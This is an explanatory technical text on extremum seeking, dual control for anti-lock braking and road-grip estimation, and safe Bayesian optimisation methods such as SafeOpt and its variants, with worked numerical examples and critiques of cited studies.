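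The oscillation reduces performance even when û is at the peak, because the input spends most of its time away from it. The average loss is about |f″(û)|a²/4. On a dry road where grip peaks at a slip of 0.15, an oscillation of ±0.02 would lose about 0.6% of the peak friction, and one of ±0.05 about 4%. A smaller oscillation loses less but produces a weaker signal, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

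Verma, Paredes Salazar and colleagues simulated anti-lock brakes with noisy sensors in *Sensor-Noise Mitigation in Extremum Seeking Control Using Adaptive Numerical Differentiation* (2025). Without noise, standard extremum seeking stopped the wheel in 16.4 seconds. With noise, it stopped the wheel within 50 seconds in only 64 of 100 trials. Adding a filter that adapts to the noise raised this to all 100. The test was harsh, since the wheel started at 336 km/h and the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.75 on a friction coefficient that never exceeded 0.6.

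Extremum seeking can also stop at the wrong peak. It estimates only the slope around û, so it climbs whichever hill it starts on and does not cross a valley to reach a higher one. This is harmless for a tyre, whose friction curve has a single peak. Turning the oscillation off after the climb doesn't work well, because once the input settles, every reading repeats the last one and the controller can no longer detect whether the peak has moved. Li and colleagues point out that designers usually fix the oscillation in advance, so it does not adjust to how much the controller still has to learn.

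### Following a signal to its source

The same method can steer a robot towards the source of a light, a sound or a chemical. The input is the robot's position, and the robot produces the oscillation by weaving.

Palanikumar, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free source seeking of exponentially convergent unicycle*, studied signals that change with the fourth power of the distance from the source. Halving the distance cuts the slope to an eighth, so a robot that follows the slope becomes very slow near the source. They chose an oscillation that makes the robot respond to the third derivative, which shrinks only in proportion to the distance. The robot then approaches a small region around the source exponentially fast. They proved this for an idealised vehicle and tested the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, including in a search for a light source.

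*Servos for Local Map Exploration Onboard Nonholonomic Vehicles for Extremum Seeking* (2025) compares several controllers on a light-seeking task and reports that all of them got near the source, but some then moved away.

*Partial-Scan-and-Move Source Seeking for Mobile Robots* (Wang and Sitaldin, 2026) replaces the continuous oscillation with separate scans. The robot turns on the spot, takes readings as it turns, and calculates the set of slopes that fit them. It stops turning as soon as it finds a direction that leads towards the source for every slope in the set. In the paper's simulation, it never had to turn more than 240 degrees. The paper proves that, with a chosen probability (here 95%), the robot gets close to the source in a limited number of moves, assuming the field has no other peak or flat spot.

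### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that when a system is partly unknown, an action both changes the system and affects what the controller will learn from the next measurement. He called the problem of balancing these two effects dual control. Many controllers ignore the second effect and treat their current estimate as exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. Such a controller can get stuck with a bad estimate. For example, if it underestimates the road's grip and therefore always brakes gently, it may never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

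Computing the exact solution requires considering every possible future reading and what the controller would do after it. The same is true of the travelling robot's equation, which PLUMES approximates with a tree search. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, note that researchers have long considered this computation intractable even for systems of moderate size.

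Chen, Rhodes and Liu (2021), in *Dual Control for Exploitation and Exploration (DCEE) in autonomous search*, proposed a version of dual control that needs much less computation, for a robot looking for the source of a hazardous gas release. The robot plans one step ahead to minimise the expected squared distance between itself and the source.

In general terms, let r be the unknown best operating point and y the point that the system will reach if the controller takes action u. Let r̄ be the estimate of r after the next reading, and e = r − r̄ its error. Then

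E[(y − r)²] = E[(y − r̄ − e)²] = (y − r̄)² − 2(y − r̄)E[e] + E[e²]

Because r̄ is the average of r given the data, the error e averages zero and the middle term disappears. What remains is

E[(y − r)²] = (y − r̄)² + Var(r)

The first term is small if the action takes the system close to the estimated optimum, which is exploitation. The second is the variance that will remain after the next reading. The action affects this variance because it determines where that reading is taken. An informative action can therefore have a lower total than one that goes straight to the estimated optimum.

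Dong and colleagues' controller probes only because they assume that the next reading will match the current prediction. If the controller averaged over all possible readings instead, r̄ would vary with the reading, which would raise the average of the first term by exactly as much as the reading lowers the variance. Probing would then not reduce the expected cost. That is correct for the last move, because no later move can use the information. When the reading depends linearly on r and all the noise is Gaussian, the sum computed under Dong and colleagues' assumption equals, apart from a constant, the expected cost of two moves, the second of which goes straight to the updated estimate. So the assumption gives information the value it would have for one further move.

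To see how the probing works, take the function f(y) = 2ry − y², which peaks at the unknown r. Suppose the controller's estimate of r is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading at y then reduces the variance of r from 0.25 to 0.25/(1 + 4y²). A reading at y = 0 gives no information about r, because f is zero there whatever the value of r.

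| Next point y | Squared distance to the estimate | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.160 |

The best choice is y = 0.6, slightly beyond the estimated peak. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, the best choice is 0.501, so the probing fades as the controller learns. Extremum seeking with a fixed oscillation would continue to lose the same amount of performance. *A Goal-Oriented Approach for Active Object Detection with Exploration-Exploitation Balance* (2025), which uses the method to choose camera viewpoints, points out that it also has no weight to tune, unlike the upper confidence bound with its β.

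Dual control requires the designer to know more about the reward than extremum seeking does. Dong and colleagues assume a formula for the reward in which only a few coefficients are unknown, and a single best operating point for each set of coefficients. If the formula is wrong, the controller's estimated uncertainty may shrink around a point that isn't an optimum, whereas extremum seeking would still move up the slope of the actual reward.

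Early versions also took a lot of computing time. According to *Concurrent Active Learning in Autonomous Airborne Source Search* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021), these early algorithms ran on a remote computer and chose from a few fixed directions. Li, Chen and Yang replaced the thousands of guesses that such a program tracks with a small group of estimators, and used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. This cut the computation by a factor of 100. Dong and colleagues have since reduced the longest calculation to 83 microseconds on a typical vehicle processor. Their controller looks for the most energy-efficient cruising speed as the load on the car changes. In simulation it had lower cumulative regret than extremum seeking, and they also ran it on real hardware connected to a simulated car.

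### Braking on an unknown road

Sullivan and colleagues applied this kind of dual control to anti-lock brakes. The braking force on a tyre is the friction coefficient μ multiplied by the load on the tyre, and μ depends on the slip ratio κ. They describe this dependence with the Magic Formula, a curve that engineers commonly fit to tyre measurements:

μ = D sin[C arctan(Bκ − E(Bκ − arctan(Bκ)))]

B sets how steeply the friction rises at first, C sets the general shape, D is the peak friction, and E adjusts the curvature around the peak. The friction equals D when the sine reaches its maximum of 1, which requires the angle inside it to be 90 degrees. For their dry road (B = 5, C = 1.4601, D = 1.3, E = −10.3522), this happens at a slip of 0.15. The parameters for their three roads give these curves:

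| Slip ratio | Dry road | Wet road | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | **1.30** | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 (locked) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Friction peaks at a slip of 0.104 on the wet road and 0.18 on snow. At a slip of 0.01 the three roads are hard to tell apart, and at 0.05 the wet road has slightly more friction than the dry one. Gentle braking therefore reveals little about the maximum friction available. On snow the friction curve is almost flat from 0.10 to 0.30, so the exact peak is hard to find, but missing it sacrifices very little friction.

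The controller knows none of the four road parameters and has only noisy measurements of the car's speed and its wheel speeds. It estimates all seven quantities with a particle filter, which keeps a large number of guesses, or particles. Each particle is a complete set of values for the speeds and for B, C, D and E. At the start the road parameters are spread over wide ranges, with D anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6. At every time step, the filter

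1. uses each particle's values to predict the next speeds,
2. gives more weight to particles whose predictions match the measurements,
3. copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones when too few carry most of the weight, and
4. shifts the copies slightly, so that they do not all stay identical.

The average of the particles is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

The filter is slow to recover from a sudden change of road because its particles have already gathered around the old road's parameters. When the simulated road turned from dry to wet, the basic filter took nearly 1.5 seconds to recover, and for over a second no particle had the correct peak friction. Sullivan and colleagues added a reset for when the uncertainty about the maximum force rises above its initial level. The reset spreads the road parameters over their full ranges again but keeps the speed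 estimates. The new estimate then settled within about 0.1 seconds.

To choose the brake torque, the controller considers a fixed set of changes to the current one. For each change it predicts the tyre force using 40 representative particles, and picks the change with the lowest

J = |F̄ − F̄*| + P

where F̄ is the predicted force, F̄* the predicted maximum force, and P the variance of the gap between them. This is slightly different from the general method, because the first term is a plain distance and not a squared one. The variance formula therefore doesn't strictly apply. The two terms also have different units, newtons and newtons squared, so simply measuring force in kilonewtons would make the variance count a thousand times less. The balance between exploring and exploiting is thus less automatic here than the theory suggests.

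In simulation, a Jaguar braking with only its front wheels stopped on dry, wet and snowy roads, on a road that turned from dry to wet after half a second, and from speeds between 10 and 100 mph without any retuning. No wheel locked, and on the changing road the friction stayed within 3% of the maximum once the controller had settled.

The paper compares dual control with two forms of extremum seeking in a stop from 20 m/s. One adds a sine wave to the slip, and the other repeatedly halves the range in which the best slip could lie. Dual control stopped the car in 2.274 seconds and 24.45 metres. The paper reports that this was 15% faster and 2.09 metres shorter than with the sine-wave method, and 11.7% faster and 1.56 metres shorter than with the halving method. Its headline figure of 8.5% for the distance is 2.09 metres divided by the shorter of the two distances, and dividing by the longer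 one gives 7.9%. At constant deceleration, a car that needs 2.09 metres more to stop would still be travelling at about 20 km/h where the other had stopped.

These results probably overstate dual control's advantage. The simulated tyres followed the Magic Formula, the same kind of curve the controller was fitting, and a real tyre may not match it as well. The controller also used a particle filter to remove noise, while its two competitors used simple low-pass filters. Sullivan and colleagues adjusted one setting of the sine-wave method for their car and kept the others from the original work. The result is promising, but they did not test the controller on a real car, and better-tuned extremum seeking might close some of the gap.

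### Learning the grip before an emergency

Anti-lock brakes can estimate the road's grip while they are stopping the car, but automatic emergency braking needs an estimate beforehand to determine when to start braking. From 20 m/s, a car needs about 23 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.9 and 68 metres if it is 0.3. Both values are possible on a wet road, according to *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), so a camera that correctly recognises a wet road still leaves the grip very uncertain. Overestimating the grip makes the system brake too late, while underestimating it causes unnecessary braking, which may lead drivers to switch the system off.

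Normal driving doesn't reveal the maximum friction, since a driver would have to brake or accelerate at about 10.8 m/s² to use all the grip of the dry road. In the simulation, a particle filter that only watched the driver's inputs estimated the current friction well, but its estimate of the maximum stayed uncertain.

Their solution, torque vectoring for active learning, lets the car test the road without noticeably changing its speed. It is meant for electric cars with separate motors for the wheels. The dual controller drives the rear wheels towards their maximum force, and the front wheels make up the difference, so that

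front force + rear force = mass × the acceleration the driver asked for

At a steady speed, the two forces on the car cancel, so the rear tyres can reach the peak of the friction curve while the driver is cruising.

The car starts a test only if its estimate of the maximum force is uncertain enough, the tyres have enough grip to run the test and still follow the driver's inputs, and the predicted speed is below the critical speed at which the car would start to oversteer (turn more sharply than the driver intended). The controller blends the test in and out over about a second to avoid a jolt. When the reading from the rain sensor behind the windscreen changes, the filter resets its estimates of the road conditions.

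In a simulated 400-second drive, the road surface changed nine times. A typical test took 2.5 seconds, of which the car needed only 0.5 to identify the surface. On one stretch of snow, the estimated peak friction was 0.284 and the true value was 0.3. The tests raised average power from 6.84 to 10.4 kW, or from 1.10 to 1.93 kW if the car recovered energy while braking. Most drivers will meet far fewer than nine changes in under seven minutes, so the tests should normally add much less to average power.

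When the road changed from snow to wet 320 seconds into the drive, the driver was using too much of the available grip for the car to test the road. Its estimate of the grip limit stayed uncertain and inaccurate for up to 25 seconds, which would have left it unprepared for an emergency. The car is least able to test the road when the driver is already using much of the grip, which is also when an accurate estimate matters most.

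### What happens past the peak

Both systems work right at the peak, so small errors will sometimes take a tyre past it. The wheel then locks unless the error is corrected quickly. On the simulated dry road, a locked tyre has 23% less grip than one at the peak.

Losing sideways grip is more dangerous. A tyre that uses nearly all its grip for braking has little left for cornering. Locked front wheels cannot steer, so the car goes straight on, and too much slip at the rear wheels can make it spin. De Vries and colleagues therefore reduce their race car's target slip as its sideways acceleration rises, reaching zero in hard corners. They also limit the range of slips the search may use. Sullivan and colleagues consider only straight-line braking in their anti-lock system and leave sideways stability to other systems.

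The anti-lock controller has no limit on the chance of overshooting the peak. Its cost function measures the distance from the maximum force, regardless of which side of the peak the tyre is on. On the dry road, slips of 0.10 and 0.30 give the same friction, 1.13, so the first term of the cost is the same for both, although only 0.10 is on the stable side. The variance term can even favour a step past the estimated peak, as in the example with y = 0.6. In the simulations this did no harm, because the controller could release the brakes at the next time step. The controller relies on fast corrections and a good estimate. If the filter's estimate still corresponds to a dry road when the tyre has reached a wet one, the controller will keep aiming for a force that the road cannot provide.

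The torque-vectoring system does have a safety check, which compares the car's speed with the critical speed. In the 400-second drive, the check predicted danger on a wet road at 35.3 m/s (79 mph) and prevented the test. The check matters because the system tests the rear wheels, whose loss of grip causes oversteer. But it uses the same friction estimates that the test is supposed to improve, so it is least reliable just after the road has changed. In the paper's tyre model, cornering stiffness (a tyre's resistance to being pushed sideways) falls to zero at the peak, so a rear axle at the peak would make the critical speed very low. It isn't clear why the check prevented so few tests.

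The check compares one predicted speed with one predicted limit, with no margin for the uncertainty in either. Algorithms with certified safe sets include such a margin in every trial.

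## Algorithms that search only where they expect to be safe

In the running example, the upper-confidence rule with β = 2 jumps from x = 0 to x = 2, where f has a 46% chance of being below the safety limit of zero. A simple remedy is to apply the rule only to points whose lower confidence bound is above the limit. But the rule selects points that might have high values, so it may never measure a mediocre point at the edge of the permitted region, even when a much better point lies just beyond it, and the search can stall. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which also measures points that might enlarge the permitted region.

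### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidate points, a safety threshold h and at least one starting point that the engineer knows to be safe. Before each trial, it

1. computes the confidence bounds at every candidate, l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), keeping any earlier bound that was tighter,
2. updates the safe set, which contains every point that the bounds certify as safe,
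3. lists the possible maximisers, the safe points whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set,
4. lists the possible expanders, the safe points where a high reading could certify at least one new point, and
5. measures at the maximiser or expander with the widest gap between its bounds.

SafeOpt uses pessimistic lower bounds to certify that a point is safe, because wrongly certifying one can cause an accident. Wrongly identifying a point as an expander only wastes a trial, so SafeOpt uses optimistic upper bounds to look for expanders.

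The original version certifies new points with a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. If a safe point x has a lower bound of l(x), every point within (l(x) − h)/L of it must also be safe. In the example, the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.59, so the agent may move up to 0.59 in either direction if L = 1, but only 0.30 if L = 2. Because the user has to guess L, many later versions drop it and certify a point whenever its own lower bound is above h, an option Sui and colleagues had already suggested.

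With the simpler rule, a threshold of 0 and β = 2, the reading of 0.8 at x = 0 certifies the points where

0.8 k(x, 0) / 1.01 ≥ 2 √(1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01)

This requires a kernel value of at least 0.934, which holds within about 0.37 of x = 0. At x = 2 the lower bound is −1.87, so the agent may not go there. All the certified points are still possible maximisers, since none has an upper bound below 0.99 and the highest lower bound is 0.59. The standard deviation is 0.10 at x = 0 and 0.37 at the edges, so the agent measures at an edge. The two edges are equally uncertain, and the table shows what happens if the agent goes right and gets some plausible readings.

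| Trial | Point measured | Reading | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.9 | −0.44 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.2 | −0.47 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.4 | −0.49 to 2.48 |

The second reading moves the right edge far because two nearby readings also show the slope, and this smooth kernel lets the model extend that slope some distance. If the second reading had been 0.6 instead of 0.9, the edge would have moved only to 0.67.

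The agent can't measure at x = 2 until its fifth trial, whereas the unrestricted rule goes there on its second. According to the model, each trial at an edge has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. Together, three such trials carry a risk of almost 7%, compared with 46% for the direct jump. Even on the fifth trial, SafeOpt would choose the new edge at 2.48 over x = 2, because the edge is more uncertain.

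### What SafeOpt guarantees

Suppose that the agent can learn f only to within some accuracy ε. From a set of safe points, it can then certify any point x′ for which some safe point x satisfies

f(x) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h

Adding these points and repeating the step until no new points qualify gives the reachable set. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial of SafeOpt is safe and, after enough trials, the point with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of the best reachable value.

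This need not be the best point overall. In the running example, the algorithm can't reach x = 2 if f dips below zero between x = 0.5 and x = 1. It also can't get past a stretch where f is above the threshold by less than ε.

The number of trials t that the proof requires satisfies

t / (β²γₜ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σₙ²)

Here γₜ is the maximum information gain and N is the number of points the agent could reach if it learned f exactly. With 100 such points, a noise variance of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, t must be at least 17,500 times β²γₜ. Even with β = 2 and γₜ = 10, that would be 700,000 trials. Like the regret bound of the upper-confidence rule, this bound shows that the method converges but does not predict how long a real search takes.

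The guarantee also holds only if the confidence bounds contain the true function. The proof uses the very large β that Srinivas and colleagues derived for a fixed function, but practical implementations usually use heuristics instead. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, these heuristics invalidate all the safety guarantees.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with the unrestricted upper-confidence rule and with the same rule restricted to the safe set. They ran 100 trials on each of 100 random functions, from 100 different starting points. SafeOpt had lower average regret than the restricted rule, which sometimes got stuck because it didn't measure low-value points just above the safety limit. The unrestricted rule had negative regret because regret was defined relative to the best reachable point, and this rule found better points outside the reachable set.

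They also ran the three methods on film ratings, where a film counted as safe if the user had given it an average or better rating. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had rated 5, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which were safe. The unrestricted rule's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. A third test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. SafeOpt and the restricted rule got very similar average responses, so deliberately searching for expanders does not always improve the results.

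### Several limits at once

The original SafeOpt uses one function for both performance and safety. A single function suits a patient's response to treatment, but a car that follows its path well can still swing dangerously on a straight road. Berkenkamp (2016) introduced SafeOpt-MC, which extends the theory to several safety limits that are separate from performance. Each function gets its own confidence bounds, and a point enters the safe set only if it satisfies every limit.

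Safety functions separate from f make the search harder. When f is its own safety function, moving towards higher values also moves the agent away from danger. Otherwise, the agent may have to pass through points that perform poorly to reach a better setting, or the best setting may lie right beside a limit. For example, a drone's shortest route may pass very close to an obstacle.

### Where to expand first

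SafeOpt mixes expanding the safe set with optimisation on every trial. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* that always measuring the most uncertain point can make the measured performance fluctuate, so the search has trouble settling. StageOpt, published in 2018, first enlarges the safe set and only then looks for the maximum inside it.

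Wang and colleagues' own algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, also works in two stages. It replaces the complicated list of expanders with the points on the edge of the safe set. They proved that if the outer region is large enough, its most uncertain point lies on that edge, as it does in the running example. In the second stage, the algorithm applies the upper-confidence rule within the safe set. They designed it for systems such as an electric motor whose controllers have six numbers to tune and whose trials take several minutes each. In hardware experiments on such a motor, it found good settings more efficiently than earlier safe methods.

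StageOpt may use many trials on parts of the safe set that cannot contain the maximum. In the running example the readings rise to the right, yet a full expansion stage would also explore the left. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an add-on that avoids this. An ordinary search rule that ignores safety suggests a point. If the point is already in the safe set, the agent measures it. If not, the agent measures safe points that help to determine whether the suggested point is safe. In the example, the agent would have little reason to explore the left if the rule suggested x = 2. Turchetta and colleagues report that GoOSE performed better than other algorithms in their tests.

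*Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) compares SafeOpt and GoOSE with two other methods on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem for chemical plants. One only takes steps within a trusted neighbourhood of the current setting. The other, StableOpt, looks for settings that still work well under worst-case disturbances. The comparison covered convergence speed, handling of unknown limits, practicality and robustness, and found that the methods have different strengths. SafeOpt and GoOSE had trouble with continuous settings because both rely on a grid of candidates. In their standard forms, SafeOpt, GoOSE and StableOpt also cannot handle several safety limits, but SafeOpt-MC extends SafeOpt to do so.

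The grid is a serious problem with many settings. Sui and colleagues used 50 values for each of two settings, which gives 2,500 candidates. With six settings, the same spacing gives 15.6 billion. One alternative, LineBO, searches along one line through the space at a time, but Wang and colleagues note that it often needs hundreds of trials and sometimes over a thousand. Running that many trials wears out a motor, though it is fine in a simulator.

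### Reaching a separate safe region

None of these variants can cross an unsafe gap. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, found a way to do it when a trial unfolds over time and the agent can interrupt it. Their algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. In the local stage, it works much like SafeOpt. It also records the states that the robot passes through, along with the controller in use, which it now knows to be safe from those states.
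2. In the global stage, it tries a controller outside the safe set and monitors the robot. If the robot is about to move too far from the recorded states, the algorithm switches to a controller that it knows to be safe from there.

If the new controller completes its run without a switch, the agent has found a new safe region, and the local stage starts again from there. If the algorithm finds no new region, it stops and recommends the best controller it has found.

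An earlier method, GoSafe, worked on the same principle but searched a grid of the robot's possible states as well as its controllers, which was difficult with more than three state variables. GoSafeOpt uses only the states that the robot visits. Sukhija and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with seven joints, where separate safe regions occur, and it found considerably better controllers than SafeOpt.

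SafeOpt requires each controller to be safe for the whole trial, while GoSafeOpt only requires the robot to stay safe, whichever controllers it uses along the way. GoSafeOpt therefore needs frequent measurements of the state and a known limit on how far the robot can move between measurements. The safety limit must apply to each moment separately, like a minimum distance to an obstacle, rather than to a total over the run, because two controllers that each stay within such a total could exceed it together. The robot must also still be able to recover from its current state, which may be impossible for a car that is already sliding.

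Data from similar systems can also reveal separate safe regions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* applies this idea to mobile phone antennas. To tune an antenna's tilt, the algorithm looks for another antenna that has responded similarly to changes in a different setting, such as beam width. It adds ten of that antenna's tilt results to the model before the search begins. In one example, this created three separate safe regions. The algorithm treats the transferred results as real measurements of the new antenna, so if the two antennas respond similarly to changes in beam width but not in tilt, an unsafe setting could look safe.

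### Measuring information about safety

SafeOpt measures its most uncertain point, which isn't always the most useful one. If a point is uncertain because its readings are very noisy, one more reading reveals little. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring the safe point that reveals the most about whether some other point is safe.

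For any point z, the only question is whether f(z) is above or below the limit. The entropy of this yes-or-no question is highest when the chance is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. With the threshold at zero, it is very close to

H(z) = log(2) exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π log 2))

The score of a safe point x is the largest expected reduction in this entropy that a reading there would bring about:

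a(x) = max over z of { H(z) − E[H(z) after a reading at x] }

With the approximation, the average has an exact formula, so the agent doesn't have to simulate readings. After the first reading in the running example, H is 0.59 at x = 1. Another reading at x = 0 would reduce it by 0.001, while a reading at the edge of the safe set, x = 0.37, would reduce it by 0.27.

This score only helps enlarge the safe set, so the algorithm combines it with max-value entropy search, which scores points by how much information they would give about the maximum. On each trial, the agent measures at the point where the larger of the two scores is highest. This works best when performance and safety are on similar scales. The agent has to search over both x and z, so choosing a point means optimising over twice as many variables as there are settings.

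The 2024 version of *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* compares this algorithm with SafeOpt and with max-value entropy search restricted to the safe set. On 50 random functions of two settings, the new algorithm and SafeOpt had similar regret. The restricted entropy search did about as well as both when performance and safety were the same function, but very badly when the two functions were independent. This fits the earlier point about separate limits. When f is its own safety function, the edge of the safe set is often a promising place to look for the maximum, and searching there also expands the set.

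The new algorithm clearly outperformed SafeOpt in two situations. In one, the route to the best point passed through a stretch just above the limit, and SafeOpt was slow unless given a good Lipschitz constant. In the other, with four or six settings, readings were noisier in half of the space. The new algorithm took the noise into account and measured more often in the quieter half, while SafeOpt measured both halves about equally often. In a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, the two again did about equally well.

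### Limits that change over time

SafeOpt never removes a point from its safe set, so if rain starts halfway through a test, a braking setting that was safe on the dry road stays certified as safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, an algorithm whose safe set can shrink. TVSafeOpt includes time in the kernel and subtracts an extra margin to cover the most that the safety function could have changed since the last step. If f could fall by 0.05 per trial in the running example, this margin alone would bring the lower bound at x = 0 from 0.59 to below zero after twelve trials, unless the agent measured there again.

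In a simulated problem where even the starting point became unsafe at times, SafeOpt's safe set contained unsafe points, while TVSafeOpt's contained none. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% lower cumulative regret. On a model of a gas compressor station, it misclassified far fewer unsafe settings as safe than SafeOpt did, but it also identified less of the safe region. TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty, so a moving car would need a fallback.

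### When high values are the hazard

A robot that maps radiation or a forest fire faces the reverse problem, because the places with the highest readings are the most dangerous. A point is now safe if f(x) stays at or below a limit, so the agent has to check the upper bound:

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ limit

The upper-confidence rule maximises this same score, so the rule would send the robot to the places it should avoid. With a limit of 1 in the running example, the agent could move only 0.03 from x = 0, because the upper bound there is already 0.99.

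Qureshi, Satharasi and colleagues (2026) built a robot that maps such fields (*A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes*). It plans its measuring points in advance by repeatedly choosing the point with the highest variance. It can do this because the variance doesn't depend on the readings. After each reading, it marks every grid point that fails the upper-bound test. It then fits circles to the marked areas using the Hough transform, an image-processing method for finding shapes. If a planned point falls inside a circle, the robot moves it to the nearest place outside, and moves it back if the area later turns out to be safe. A path planner treats the circles as obstacles.

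In a simulation with two sources and 100 planned points, some early measurements fell inside the hazardous areas. Qureshi and colleagues explain that the model had too little data at that stage. They proved that points passing the upper-bound test are safe with high probability, but the robot avoids only the fitted circles, so the guarantee doesn't cover every point it may visit. At the start, almost every point fails the test, and a map marked nearly everywhere may not contain any clear circles to fit.

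The circles may also have been too small. In the simulation their radius could be at most 0.15, but the field exceeds the limit within 0.169 of each source. A single circle would therefore miss about a fifth of the hazardous area around a source, although several overlapping circles could cover it. The team also ran the robot in a laboratory, where it mapped the light from ceiling lamps with 35 planned measurements from each of four starting positions.

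The robot can't drive to the maximum here, but it can look for the highest value that it can safely measure. If the field crosses the limit, that value is the limit, and the task is to find where the field crosses it. It is often more useful to estimate the source's location from readings taken around it, for example by fitting a circle and taking its centre. Such an estimate remains uncertain. With the kernel from the simulation, perfect readings all along the edge of a hazardous area would reduce the standard deviation at its centre only from 1 to about 0.55. Readings further out would reduce it a little more, but the robot can't enter the area to check.

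### The price of safety

The benefit of these methods is easiest to see in the number of unsafe trials. On the random functions in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, unrestricted max-value entropy search broke the limit in about 38% of trials, compared with about 0.1% for SafeOpt and for the new algorithm. (The paper labels these numbers as percentages, 0.379 and 0.001, but a single violation in 50 runs of 100 trials would already be 0.02%, so they must be fractions.)

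One drawback of safe search is that it can take longer. In the pendulum simulation, the best safe setting was also the best setting overall, so the safe methods eventually did as well as the unrestricted search, but they took longer to get there. In the running example, the detour to x = 2 takes three extra trials. On a test track that means three more laps, which is a minor delay compared with the harm of a crash, but the mobile network's operators may have to wait a day for each trial.

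The delay increases quickly with the number of settings. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the number of trials needed for the expansion stage grows like (1/ε)^d, where ε is the acceptable uncertainty and d is the number of settings. Halving ε takes 4 times as many trials with two settings and 64 times as many with six. This is a worst-case result, but it helps explain why people often tune only a few settings at a time.

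Missing an optimum is a different kind of loss, because extra trials can't recover it. How much this matters depends on where the search starts and whether the safe region is in one piece. The engineer usually doesn't know the shape of the region or the height of the peaks outside it. A second safe starting point, perhaps from a simulator, can help more than a long search from the first. With only one starting point, the engineer may still be able to reach another region by using a backup controller or data from a similar system, but each requires assumptions that SafeOpt doesn't need.

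## What the safety guarantees assume

In the running example, each trial at the edge of SafeOpt's safe set had a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. This figure is correct only if f is a random draw from the agent's Gaussian process. SafeOpt's proofs treat f as fixed but unknown, and only the noise as random. If someone repeated the whole search many times on the same car, at most a fraction δ of the searches should include an unsafe trial.

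The safety guarantees assume the right kernel, a limit on how wildly f can vary, a model of the noise, and a starting point the engineer already knows is safe.

### The norm of a function

A kernel defines a family of functions, which mathematicians call its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Each member is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, or the limit of such sums:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

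The size of f within this family is its norm:

‖f‖ = √(sum over all i and j of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ))

A single bump of height 0.8 has a norm of 0.8. A function that changes suddenly needs large bumps of opposite signs close together, which give it a large norm. In the running example, a function that equals 0.8 at x = 0 and falls to zero by x = 1 must have a norm of at least 1.01. This minimum rises to 1.70 if the function reaches zero by x = 0.5, and to 4.04 if it does so by x = 0.2. So if the engineer knows that the norm is at most B, dangerous points can't lie too close to a good reading.

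### Where the assumptions enter β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula for β that follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

B is the limit on the norm. R describes the real noise, which must be no more prone to large errors than Gaussian noise with standard deviation R. σₙ² is the noise variance in the model. If the model's noise level is correct, R/σₙ is 1. A wrong kernel affects the table K, the predictions, the standard deviations and the norm itself.

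The starting point does not appear in β. There are no measurements to calculate from before the first reading, so the safety of the first trial depends entirely on what the engineer already knows.

This β is far smaller than the one Srinivas and colleagues derived for a fixed function. With B = 1, an information gain of 10 and δ = 0.1, it is at most about 6, while theirs is almost 1,000. A smaller δ doesn't raise it much. After the first reading of the running example, with B = 1, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises β from 4.0 to 5.3.

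B matters much more. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, β is 4.7, and the reading of 0.8 certifies points within 0.13 of x = 0, compared with 0.37 for β = 2. With B = 10, the reading certifies no points, and the agent would need four readings at x = 0, averaging 0.8, to raise the lower bound above the limit even at that point.

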